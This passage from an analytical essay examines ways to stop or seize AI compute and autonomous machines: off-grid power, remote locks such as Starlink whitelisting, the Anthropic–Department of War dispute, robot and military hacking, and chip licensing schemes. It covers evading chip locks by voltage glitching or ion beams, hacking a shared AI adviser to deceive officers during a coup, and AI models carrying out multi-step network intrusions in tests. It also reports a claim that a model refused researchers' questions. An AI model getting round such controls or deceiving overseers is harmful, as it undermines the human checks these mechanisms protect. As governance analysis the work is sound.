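Stopping a cluster is easier than finding it. If the authorities know the address, a utility can disconnect a small site as quickly as a large one. How long the site can keep running after that depends on its own power supply.

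### Generators, solar panels and moving abroad

Someone with a small cluster could run it almost indefinitely on diesel. A 1.1 MW diesel generator fits in a shipping container, and many hospitals own one. It would burn roughly 7,000 litres of fuel a day, so one tanker lorry could supply it for about four days. Deliveries that frequent might attract attention, but that would not matter to a ruler who controlled the roads.

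Solar panels with batteries need no fuel. Running 1.1 MW for a day takes about 27 megawatt-hours (MWh), and in a sunny place each megawatt of panels produces about 5 MWh a day. Allowing for losses, the cluster would need about 6 MW of panels on 12 hectares, plus 18 MWh of batteries to run for 16 hours without good sun. At rough prices of $1 million per megawatt of panels and $250,000 per megawatt-hour of batteries, the system would cost about $10 million, less than half as much as the chips. The owner could pause the chips or run a generator during cloudy weeks. New inverters might be harder to buy in the United States, because its ban covers new foreign inverter models.

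Powering Colossus in the same way would take about 1,600 MW of panels and 32 square kilometres of land. Large AI companies that don't want to wait for the grid mostly use gas instead. When Colossus opened in 2024, the local grid could supply only a small part of its power, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers and had its first 100,000 chips running about four months after work began. By spring 2025, an environmental group had counted 35 turbines on the site, with a combined capacity of more than 400 MW. The company had no air permit for them and argued that temporary turbines did not need one, and that July the county approved 15 turbines.

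In Texas, the delays and new rules gave developers a further reason to leave the grid. The day after Abbott's August letter, lawyers writing in Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections And The ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026) suggested that companies in a hurry consider options that avoid ERCOT's process. A site with no grid connection generally falls outside that process, although it may still have to register with the commission, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026). Chevron is developing an off-grid gas plant to supply Microsoft.

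A gas plant large enough to power a large data centre still needs a pipeline and usually a permit, so generating electricity on site moves control from the utility to the gas supplier and the environmental agency. The plant is also easy to see from the air, so the site remains detectable. But on-site generation weakens any safeguard that depends only on the grid, because cutting grid power in an emergency has little effect on a site that never uses it.

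Companies can also move to another state or country. New York imposed a year-long halt on data centres in July 2026, shortly before the Texas pause (IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*), but developers could still build in other states, Malaysia or the Gulf. Collins and Bronk (2025) note in *AI Geoeconomics* that China has a larger grid than the United States, has spare capacity and builds power plants and lines much faster. A restriction on American data centres alone could therefore help China, and it would not restrict a Chinese ruler.

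Governments can limit relocation if they control the companies involved. The American rules that the Trump administration withdrew in May 2025 would have required American data-centre companies to keep at least half of their computing capacity in the United States and no more than a quarter outside a group of allied countries. Such limits would not bind companies based elsewhere.

Bitcoin mining, in which computers earn money by solving mathematical puzzles, is the closest test of relocation. China had nearly half of the world's mining capacity in spring 2021, when its government ordered miners to stop. The network's total computing power roughly halved by July, then recovered by the end of the year as miners set up in the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China still had about a fifth of the total that autumn, probably because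 some miners carried on in secret. AI companies would probably take longer to recover, because AI clusters are harder to move than mining machines and need fast connections between their computers.

The workaround time therefore depends mostly on the data centre's size. A cluster of 750 chips can switch to a generator in seconds if it already has one, or within days if the owner has to rent one. A company that needs a few hundred megawatts can bring in enough small turbines in several months if it can find them and the authorities do not intervene. A state that wants several gigawatts will usually have to wait years for large turbines, transformers and power lines, unless it already has spare power, as China does.

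## Remote shut-off, supplier refusal and hacking of machines

A robot or drone with a charged battery keeps working after someone cuts off grid power, but it may stop if its maker switches off a service it depends on. Even if thousands of people own robots, a single company that supplies all the software might be able to stop every robot, or even direct them. So might the company's government or a hacker who breaks into its servers.

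Unlike an export ban, remote control could restrain a ruler who has already bought his machines. But it could also let a would-be ruler command other people's machines.

### How outsiders keep control after a sale

A maker or service provider can keep some control over a machine in four main ways:

| Point of control | What the outsider can do | How the owner might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Network link | Cut off the commands, video or maps the machine needs | Use radio, cable or another satellite network |
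| Software update | Add or remove functions, or limit where the machine works | Refuse updates, and go without security fixes |
| Activation key | Stop the machine from starting without approval | Alter the software or replace the control unit |
| Cloud service | Shut down remote computers that do part of the work | Run the software on local hardware |

Chipmakers could in principle build similar controls into AI chips. Most of these methods only let an outsider stop a machine, but whoever writes its updates could also make it do something new. If the ruler in the policing estimate bought all 150,000 robots from one foreign company, a single update could disable his police force, unless he had stopped accepting updates.

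A lock can also work without a network connection. In 2022, several trains made by the Polish company Newag would not start after an independent workshop serviced them. Security researchers hired by the workshop reported that the trains' software contained instructions to disable them after a long stay at a competitor's site. Newag denies responsibility. The railway that owned the trains had not known about any lock.

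### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink is SpaceX's satellite internet service. Customers own the terminals, but SpaceX decides where they work. Ukraine's forces have acquired hundreds of thousands of terminals since 2022, and use them to direct drones and communicate where there is no other secure network.

Three unnamed people told Reuters that Musk ordered a SpaceX engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian offensive in the south (reprinted in The Asian Age as *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory*, 2025). At least a hundred terminals stopped working. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*, the shutdown affected the area near Beryslav, where Ukrainian troops were trying to surround Russian forces. The encirclement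 failed, but Ukraine retook Beryslav that November.

Musk said in March 2025 that Starlink would never turn off its terminals in Ukraine. But by his own account he refused a Ukrainian request in 2022 to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. If Reuters' sources are right, he also disrupted a Ukrainian offensive from another continent with one instruction to an employee.

Russian troops used Starlink too, on terminals that came through other countries and that front men had registered. In late 2025 they began attaching terminals to drones that could hit targets up to 80 kilometres behind the front, according to Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* Ukraine and SpaceX responded in three steps:

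- **By 31 January 2026,** they had begun to block terminals moving faster than 90 kilometres an hour, to stop their use on drones.
- **On 2 February,** Ukraine's defence minister announced a "whitelist" of approved terminals. Soldiers register theirs through a military platform and civilians through public service centres or a government website.
- **On 5 February,** SpaceX cut off terminals in Ukraine that were not on the list.

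Russian units had to rely mainly on older means of communication for several days, according to *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026) from OSW, a Polish research institute. A source in Ukraine's General Staff told Interfax-Ukraine that Russia was attacking less in some areas (bne IntelliNews, *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked*, 2026). Within weeks, Ukrainian forces had advanced 10 to 12 kilometres in two places on the southern front. Estimates of the territory they retook range from just over 200 square kilometres (The Insider) to 400 (United24 Media, *Ukraine Recaptures 400 Sq Km of Territory*).

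It is hard to say how much of this was due to Starlink. Sedlák (2026), in *Ukrainian battlefield gains expose Russia's communications problems*, attributes most of it to communications failures. But he notes that reports of new Ukrainian offensives had begun before the cut-off, and Russia made its problems worse by slowing down Telegram, a messaging app its soldiers used to share coordinates and drone footage. Kolomychenko expected inconvenience and inefficiency, "but not the collapse of command systems".

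Russia quickly found substitutes for Starlink, but they were poor. By 9 February, four days after the cut-off, it was delivering large numbers of terminals that used Russian satellites. Some units put big antennas on tall buildings, where Ukrainian forces could see them from kilometres away and attack them. United24 Media quotes a warning that Russia could have its own network along much of the front within a year, while Sedlák thinks matching Starlink's efficiency may take several years. Russia's planned competitor to Starlink missed its first launches in December 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia's War Effort* (2026).

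The whitelist gives the Ukrainian government a say in which terminals work, but SpaceX still operates the network. The company disabled the equipment of Ukraine's enemy, and it could also cut off the registered terminals that Ukraine's forces now depend on.

### Stolen tractors and locked drones

In spring 2022, Russian troops took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. They moved some of them more than 700 miles (about 1,100 kilometres) to Chechnya, but could not start the combine harvesters because someone had locked them remotely. CTV News carries the original CNN report, which relies on one unnamed contact for the details. The trade publication Farm Equipment says the dealership, Agrotek, locked the harvesters.

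The lock made the harvesters much less useful, but not worthless. The contact told CNN that the thieves seemed to have found consultants to help them bypass it, and could in any case sell the machines for parts. The thieves had good reason to expect that a bypass existed, because journalists had reported in 2017 that American farmers were buying unofficial John Deere software from Ukraine to get around the same kind of lock, which kept them from repairing their own tractors.

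Drone makers have similar locks. For years, DJI's software stopped its drones from taking off near airports and other sensitive sites. In 2017 an update extended the restricted zones to much of Iraq and Syria, where Islamic State was using small drones in combat, but people were already selling ways to remove the limits. In January 2025 DJI replaced most of its compulsory restrictions in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss.

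Both armies in Ukraine fly DJI drones against the company's wishes. Many Russian units install unofficial software that removes DJI's limits. In July 2025 the developers of one such program said that hackers had disrupted the system for installing it. Drones already in the field kept flying, but installation depended on servers the units did not control, so they could not prepare new drones until the developers restored the service.

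These cases suggest that a remote lock is more likely to delay a determined army than to stop it. A lock on a simple drone is especially weak because the owner can replace the flight controller for less than $200. A humanoid robot would be much harder to unlock because it has dozens of joints and software written for its particular body.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

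AI developers can also refuse to support particular uses of their models. Such a refusal led to a dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic and the US Department of War, which used Anthropic's Claude models in its information systems. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a court opinion. In January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts.

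- **24 February 2026:** Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the new terms.
- **26 February:** Anthropic refused.
- **3 March:** Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk".
- **6 March:** The department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.
- **26 March:** A federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic at an early stage of one of its two lawsuits.
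- **8 April:** The appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation under a different law.
- **27 August:** The California court struck down the first designation.
- **25 September:** The Washington court upheld the second by two votes to one.

The California court found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the rulings differ partly because the law in the California case concerns risks from an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that by November Anthropic had challenged the Washington ruling, which remained in force.

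The department's main argument was that a model might refuse to cooperate during a military operation and people might die as a result. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The court thought the concern was reasonable even though Anthropic had no hostile intent.

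Anthropic apparently could not have switched Claude off. An Anthropic executive testified that the model ran on an isolated network with no remote access or kill switch, and that the company could not update it without the department's knowledge, according to *When the Court Said Orwellian*. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery. Anthropic's influence came from its contract, the behaviour it had trained into Claude and the updates it could offer.

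Within days of Anthropic's refusal, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the department's classified networks. OpenAI said the agreement contained similar limits on surveillance and weapons. The 180 days allowed for removing Claude roughly indicate how long a large organisation expects to need to replace an AI supplier.

Refusing a government may also become more expensive. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the Washington ruling could let agencies exclude American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the agencies want to do. A company that expects to lose its federal customers if it refuses has a strong reason to accept their terms.

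Supplier refusal also faces a reasonable democratic objection. Voters did not choose Amodei or Musk, and an elected government has a good claim to decide how its own forces operate. *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), from the digital rights group EFF, welcomed the result of the California ruling but criticised Congress for leaving Americans' privacy to the "whims of private companies". A law against mass surveillance would bind every supplier. But a ruler trying to seize power may ignore the law, and a supplier's refusal could still matter then.

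### Why open weights remove the developer's check

A developer can refuse a customer only while the customer needs something from it, and a ruler who has downloaded an open-weight model needs nothing more.

The Department of War already ran Claude on an isolated network, but the model still behaved as Anthropic had trained it to. Someone with the weights can also change that behaviour. An open model would be a few months behind the best closed ones, but that would matter little for checking identities or reading messages. If the servers are ready, switching to one could take days rather than the department's 180 days.

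Open weights take away a developer's power to cut off a dictator, but they also protect other users from losing access. A hospital, a Ukrainian drone company or a resistance group that runs its own copy of a model does not have to worry that a foreign executive will withdraw it.

Manufacturers of physical machines keep more control over their products than developers keep over freely available models. A ruler could put a free model in charge of 150,000 foreign-made robots, and the manufacturer might still be able to disable the motors or refuse to activate replacements. When models are freely available, locks on machines may be a better safeguard than model developers' terms of use. But the locks can protect the public only if the manufacturer wants to stop the ruler and still has access to the machines, and a domestic manufacturer may have to obey him.

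### Hacking a force instead of building one

Someone without an army of machines could try to take over an existing one. Davidson and colleagues argue that once militaries rely on fully autonomous systems, an attacker with far better hacking abilities than everyone else could disable some machines and use others to stage a coup. They say this is not possible today because military machines are not autonomous or common enough.

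The attacker may not have to command any weapons. In one scenario, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it so that it tells those officers, all at once, that the coup has succeeded and has the military's support. The message would serve the same purpose as a broadcast from a captured radio station, but each officer would receive it privately from a source he trusted.

Davidson and colleagues worry especially about shared flaws, because one AI project might design most military systems and reuse the same software. Buying from several makers helps, but less than it seems. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of finding a way into each maker's machines:

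- If one maker supplies the whole force, the attacker has a 50% chance of controlling all of it.
- If five makers each supply a fifth and share no flaws, the chance of controlling all of it falls to 0.5⁵, or about 3%.
- But the chance of controlling at least one fifth rises to 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

If a fifth of the force is enough to take power, variety alone would make the attacker's job easier, unless the other four-fifths step in.

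Hackers have disabled large numbers of machines at once in a war. About an hour before Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, hackers attacked a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat and disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe, including many in Ukraine. Western governments blamed Russia. The attack also cut remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines, mostly in Germany, although they kept generating power. Viasat took weeks to send out tens of thousands of replacement modems.

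### Security flaws in commercial robots

Researchers have found flaws in commercial robots that could let an outsider take control. In 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that Unitree's Go1 robot dog came with a remote access service that Unitree had not told owners about. It allowed anyone with the right key to find connected robots, watch through their cameras and control them. The researchers counted about 1,900 robots that had used the service. Unitree said hackers had obtained the key illegally, and it shut the service down.

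That September, Makris and Finisterre described a more serious flaw in several newer models, including the G1 and H1 humanoids. Someone within Bluetooth range could take full control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby without human help. In a warehouse or barracks full of identical machines, one infected robot might infect all the others.

The security company Alias Robotics also found that a G1 sent data about its condition to outside servers every five minutes. Sending data is much less dangerous than accepting commands, but it shows that an owner may not know who else is connected to a robot. These findings lend some support to the American agencies that worried about someone taking control of foreign robots. But the flaws look more like poor security than a deliberate plan. Where a robot was made is a weak guide to either, and an American robot with a shared flaw would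 be just as dangerous.

### What AI can do against computer networks

Finding flaws and using them to attack a whole network has traditionally taken skilled people many hours. AISI tests how much of this work AI models can do alone. It built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from gaining initial access to taking over the network. It estimates that a human expert would need 14 to 20 hours to complete them.

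With the same limited computing budget, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 9.8. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, with a much larger budget, averaged 22 steps and completed all 32 in 3 of its 10 attempts. A small organisation could afford that much computing.

AISI also tested models on a seven-step attack against a simulated industrial control system, the kind of network that runs physical equipment such as cooling pumps. In early 2026 no model it tested got past the third step, but AISI later reported that a newer version of Mythos had completed the attack in some attempts. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only months on hacking tasks, so anyone may soon be able to download a model with similar abilities, if they cannot already.

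The simulated networks were easier targets than well-run real ones because they had no staff watching for intruders and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that AI agents can also get into a real company's systems, but it did not show that they can get into an army's.

None of these results shows that AI could seize a military force. Armed forces keep many of their networks off the internet and encrypt the links to their weapons. An attacker who got into a defence ministry's email would still have to reach the weapons, send valid commands and keep the operators from noticing. The flaws in Unitree's robots are weak evidence about military robots, which other companies build to different standards.

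But military systems are not reliably secure. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that testers had found critical weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems they examined during development. In some cases, they took control with fairly simple tools without the operators noticing. Those tests took place between 2012 and 2017, so the military has had time to fix the flaws, but it has also connected many more systems since.

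For now, soldiers can usually turn off a hacked machine or go back to radios and rifles. A force with few human operators would have less to fall back on. If cleaning or replacing its machines took weeks, as replacing modems did for Viasat, a coup could be over before the force was working again.

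## Proposals for dividing control over hardware and force

A company that can switch off a ruler's robots might stop him from abusing them, but someone could also bribe, threaten or hack the company. Several proposals avoid relying on one party by requiring two or more to agree before AI chips run or weapons fire. Each proposal has to set how many parties must agree, because a plotter can gain control if the number is too low, and a single refusal can block all use if it is too high.

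### Weekly permission for large AI hardware

One of the simplest proposals is in *d/acc* (2025), by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Manufacturers would add a security chip to industrial AI hardware, which would then run only if it received three digital signatures a week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check.

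Buterin proposes making it possible to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two if AI seemed close to causing a catastrophe. He would turn to this only if making people legally liable for harm proved too weak. He leaves out consumer hardware because he does not want kill switches in laptops.

The same signatures would work for every device, so the key holders could not approve one machine without approving all. Buterin sees this as an advantage over laws that order a shutdown, because governments tend to exempt their own armies. The scheme also treats all countries equally, unlike export controls.

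The all-or-nothing design, however, is a weakness against a seizure of power. The key holders could stop a dictator's data centres only by stopping everyone else's, including those of his opponents, and they would be unlikely to do that over a coup in one country. Even a 99% cut would leave 200,000 of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, enough for more than 260 clusters that could each read a mid-sized country's messages. Buterin himself calls the idea a stopgap, because in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what takes a supercomputer today.

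### How a chip could check for permission

Stopping one owner without stopping everyone requires separate permission for each chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "offline licensing", in which a signed file allows a chip to do a set amount of work. A meter on the chip counts the work, and the chip slows down or stops when the allowance runs out. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions in some of its processors.

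The chip has to receive a licence to keep running, because its owner controls what data reaches it and could easily block a command to stop. If no licence arrives, the chip stops.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of tiny security circuits through each chip. Each circuit would work like this:

1. When the chip is switched on, the circuit has an allowance of zero. It generates a random number, which the owner sends to the key holder.
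2. If the key holder approves, it signs the number and returns it as a licence.
3. The circuit checks the signature with a public key that is part of the chip's wiring. This key can check signatures but cannot make them, so an attacker gains nothing by reading it.
4. If the signature is valid, the allowance goes up. Each operation uses some of it, and at zero the circuit blocks an essential function, such as sending data to the right part of the chip.

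Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot reuse an old licence. To unlock a chip by force, an attacker would have to disable most of the licence-checking circuits without damaging the neighbouring circuits that do the calculations. Each licence-checking circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

How long a licence lasts determines whether the switch could affect a coup. A plotter who had just renewed a three-month licence could keep computing until long after a coup had succeeded or failed. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would give a plotter less time but make the owner more vulnerable to a lost connection or a mistake by the key holder.

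### What a more flexible system could check

An off-switch does not reveal what the chip is doing. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors the data going in and out. They call the system a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The second processor could:

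- estimate the chip's location from how quickly it exchanges signals with a server in a known place;
- count the calculations that went into training a model;
- record which model the chip ran and whether its safeguards were on;
- encrypt a model so that it runs only on approved chips.

It could then give outsiders a signed statement that, for example, a training run stayed below a limit, without revealing the model or the data. It could also enforce the limit by blocking the chip. The owner alone or a group of states together might set the rules.

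*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes a short program that accepts new rules once enough authorised signers have approved them. It counts only valid signatures and ignores duplicates. Minor changes could need fewer signatures than major ones. New rules can also change who may sign in future, so a group that gained control once could remove the other signers and keep control permanently.

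Encryption protects only unreleased models. To restrict open-weight models, the chips would need a list of approved ones. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could sign popular models as safe, so that most chips could run them without a licence. A ruler who retrained an open model to obey only him would need permission to run it, because his version would not be on the list. But a hospital that adapted a model for its own patients would need permission too, and this requirement would remove much of the freedom that makes open models useful.

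The list would not stop a ruler from misusing an approved model either. Petrie and colleagues concede that a chip cannot detect whether someone is looking for software flaws to repair them or to exploit them. Surveillance raises the same problem, since summarising letters to a ministry takes the same kind of computing as summarising letters the police have intercepted.

### What exists and what attackers could break

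*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes flexHEGs as conceptual and recommends working on offline licences in parallel. Some parts are much closer to use than others:

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | Signature checks when a computer starts, and paid licences for processor functions | A way to license hundreds of thousands of AI chips |
| Monitoring processor | Programmable network cards and security processors | An open design that rival states can inspect |
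| Enclosure | Tamper-proof cases for small encryption devices | A case that lets out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip |
| Automatic checks | Prototypes for testing a model without revealing it | Reliable checks of work spread over many chips |

The enclosure is a particular concern. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the highest American rating for physical security, and they think states can probably break even the best enclosures available. They don't know how much it would cost to break into each chip's enclosure. If it cost $100,000, unlocking 758 chips would cost about $76 million, which a government could easily afford.

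Attackers could also make a chip accept a forged signature by briefly changing the voltage just as it checks the signature, or use an ion beam to alter individual circuits. Petrie argues that thousands of separate security circuits would make both attacks much harder, but they would not help if someone stole the signing keys. He therefore recommends requiring several parties to cooperate to use the keys. The keys also need backups, because the chips would stop working permanently if an attacker destroyed every copy.

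Petrie's design is mainly meant to stop a non-state group from unlocking 10,000 or more chips in a secret, billion-dollar project. He treats resistance to a state that attacks the chips openly as a more ambitious goal. But a ruler who has taken over a country can attack the chips openly, using the state's engineers and laboratories, and may need to unlock only a few hundred.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantees would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work on them. If work started in January 2027, that would be between late 2030 and the end of 2034. The older chips would remain useful to a ruler even after that, because chips too old to train the newest models could still run a downloaded one.

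### How many key holders should have to agree

Suppose that three independent bodies hold keys, and that each has a 0.1 chance of being corrupt. If a licence needs all three signatures, a plotter has to control all three bodies:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If any two signatures are enough, he can succeed with exactly two corrupt bodies, in any of three combinations, or with all three:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

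Requiring all three signatures therefore makes capture 28 times less likely. But honest bodies can make mistakes or quarrel. Suppose each has a 0.1 chance of wrongly withholding its signature. If all three have to sign, the chance that at least one stops the chips is 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271. If two signatures are enough, it takes two refusals to stop the chips, and the chance of that is 0.028.

| Signatures needed | Chance of capture | Chance of wrongful stoppage |
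|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.001 | 0.271 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.0005 | 0.081 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00001 | 0.410 |

Requiring approval from three of five key holders is better than requiring it from two of three on both measures, so adding honest and independent holders helps. The best threshold depends on which mistake would do more harm. Unanimity makes sense for firing a weapon, where a wrongful refusal may be much less dangerous than a wrongful approval, but it is a poor rule for chips that run hospitals.

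Frequent renewal makes stoppages more likely. If each of Buterin's three bodies had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to sign in any week, the chance of at least one worldwide shutdown in a year would be about 14%. If two signatures were enough, the chance would fall to about 1 in 6,400. But Buterin wants a pause to be easy to start, and a two-signature rule would let two bodies keep the chips running even if the third thought them dangerous.

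### When key holders are not independent

These figures assume that each key holder is captured independently. If two of the three answer to the same government and always act together, whoever controls that government has two signatures. Under a two-signature rule, the chance of capture is 0.1, the same as with one key holder. If all three have to sign, it is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, ten times as high as with independent holders.

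A shared weakness has a similar effect. Suppose one event, such as an attack on software that all three bodies use to store their keys, has a 0.05 chance of corrupting them all. Each body also has separate problems that bring its total risk to 0.1, the same as before. The chance of capture is then about 0.050 if all three must sign and 0.058 if any two are enough. Adding more bodies that use the same software cannot bring it below 0.05.

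A ruler who takes over a government also gains its regulators, its intelligence services and much influence over companies based in the country. If a regulator, a chip company and a court in that country each held a key, the ruler might soon have all three keys. Key holders in different countries, with separate funding and equipment, would be much safer. But allied governments often act together in a crisis, and nobody can measure the chance that a key holder will give in.

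### Two people for every nuclear weapon

Armed forces have divided control over their most dangerous weapons for decades. Under the American two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or launch one alone. In the underground centres that control Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A second launch centre normally has to send the same command.

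An episode in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 suggests how an additional veto can matter. American ships were dropping small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, and its captain ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. According to one officer's account, Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, persuaded the captain not to fire. Historians disagree about how close the submarine came to firing the torpedo.

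The American two-person rule for nuclear launches covers only the people who carry out an order. The president can order a nuclear strike without the agreement of Congress, the courts or the defence secretary. Requiring two officers to turn keys is good protection against a rogue officer but weak protection against a rogue president, because the officers are trained to obey any order that carries the right codes.

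A state could apply a two-person rule to armed robots and drones, for example by requiring two commanders to approve any use of force inside the country. This would offer little protection if the ruler appointed both commanders, because they would answer to the same person. A law could instead require approval from a judge or the legislature, but this would delay the response to a real emergency.

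### Buying military AI from several suppliers

Davidson and colleagues advise governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, so that one company cannot build a secret loyalty into the whole force. Using several suppliers also gives an attacker more chances to capture part of the force, as the example of five makers showed.

Two suppliers could instead share control of every machine. One company's system would operate the robot, and another's would check each order and block those that broke the rules. As with requiring key holders to be unanimous, this would make the force harder to seize but easier to disable. If an attacker had an independent 50% chance of compromising each system, he would have a 25% chance of compromising both, but a 75% chance of compromising at least one, which might be enough to paralyse the force during an invasion.

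Aircraft makers already use something similar to guard against faults. Since the 1980s, Airbus has built airliners whose flight computers have different processors and separately written software, so that one error is less likely to disable them all. However, separately written programs are less independent than they seem. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program, written separately by different programmers. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

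Open-weight models could make buying from several suppliers less effective as a safeguard. If five suppliers build on the same free model, a hidden flaw in it may end up in all five products. A government that wants its suppliers' products to differ has to check which model each supplier used, as well as how many suppliers it has.

The guarantee processors proposed for data centres might also help check weapons. Petrie and colleagues suggest that one inside a drone could confirm which limits the drone's makers had programmed. But they consider it very difficult to ensure that nobody swaps the chip during a conflict.

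### Security forces that check each other

Many rulers divide human forces as well, by setting up presidential guards, armed police or militias outside the regular army. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. Erica De Bruin studied it in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), using data on security forces in 110 countries over 50 years.

She found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who had such forces. This matters for the worry that a tenth of an army can take power while the rest waits. A separate force with its own commanders, pay and privileges has more to lose from an army coup, so it has a reason to fight instead of joining the likely winner.

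For example, on 1 August 1982, junior members of Kenya's air force took over the radio station in Nairobi and announced that they had overthrown the government. Army units and a paramilitary police force rejected the announcement and defeated the coup within about a day.

But De Bruin also found that rival forces do not reliably deter coup attempts, and that the resentment they cause in the regular army can provoke one. In Ghana, President Kwame Nkrumah had built up a guard regiment that was better equipped than the army. Army officers who resented it helped to overthrow him in February 1966. The guards fought back at his residence but lost.

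When rival forces resist a coup, the fighting can also last longer and turn into a civil war. In Sudan, for example, President Omar al-Bashir built up a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, partly as protection against his own army. In 2019 it joined the army in removing him, and in 2021 the two seized power from civilians together. They went to war with each other in April 2023, and the fighting has driven more than ten million people from their homes.

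Counterbalancing also protects whoever is in office, including a dictator. If the army, the guard and the police all answer to the president, they may stop a coup by generals but not a president who ignores an election result. Restraining such a president requires a force that answers to someone else. In the United States, governors command their states' National Guard units, but the president can call those units into federal service.

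Automation would change these incentives because robots do not resent another unit's pay, so two robot forces might coexist with less risk of provoking a coup. But they would have no privileges to defend, so whether one resisted the other would depend on its instructions and on who could change them.

### Whether chip-making states would agree

A scheme for shared control over chips needs the consent of the states that make them, above all the United States, which would be giving other countries a veto over its own industry. One possible reward, according to O'Gara and colleagues, is that governments able to check how exported chips were used might have less need to restrict exports, so chip companies could sell to more customers. They add that the checks might have to be extremely reliable before any government relaxed its controls.

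States might also agree because they fear an uncontrolled race. Petrie and colleagues describe a simple model in which states keep to an agreement if a state that breaks it has at most a 75% chance of winning the race, uncoordinated development carries at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and winning is less than about 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power.

A simplified calculation shows how these numbers fit together. If keeping the agreement is worth 1 and losing the race is worth nothing, breaking the agreement is worth:

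0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.01

So a state at these limits has almost nothing to gain by leaving. But a leader who thinks dominance would be three times as good as the present balance can expect about 2 from leaving, and will break the agreement. The agreement is therefore least stable with leaders who value dominance highly, who are the ones it most needs to restrain.

A chip-making state could gradually leave a shared control arrangement by producing chips without locks. That would take too long to help a coup, but after some years it would free a lasting dictatorship from the arrangement. Countries without advanced chip factories would find it much harder to leave. Shared control would therefore restrain rulers in most of the world more than those in the few countries that design and make the chips.

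### A shared off-switch as a means of domination

Key holders who can refuse to sign a licence can also threaten to refuse. If a country relied on AI for its hospitals, banks and defence, they could demand almost anything in return for the next signature. If every holder must sign, any one of them could make that threat alone. With three holders and a 0.1 chance that each is corrupt, there is a 0.271 chance that at least one would be willing to make it.

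Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that worldwide control over chips would have "significant potential for abuse". They offer several ways to reduce it:

- **Verification without enforcement.** The chips report how they are used, but nobody can switch them off. States would then have to respond with ordinary measures such as sanctions.
- **The same rules for everyone.** Several major states approve general rules and cannot single out one owner.
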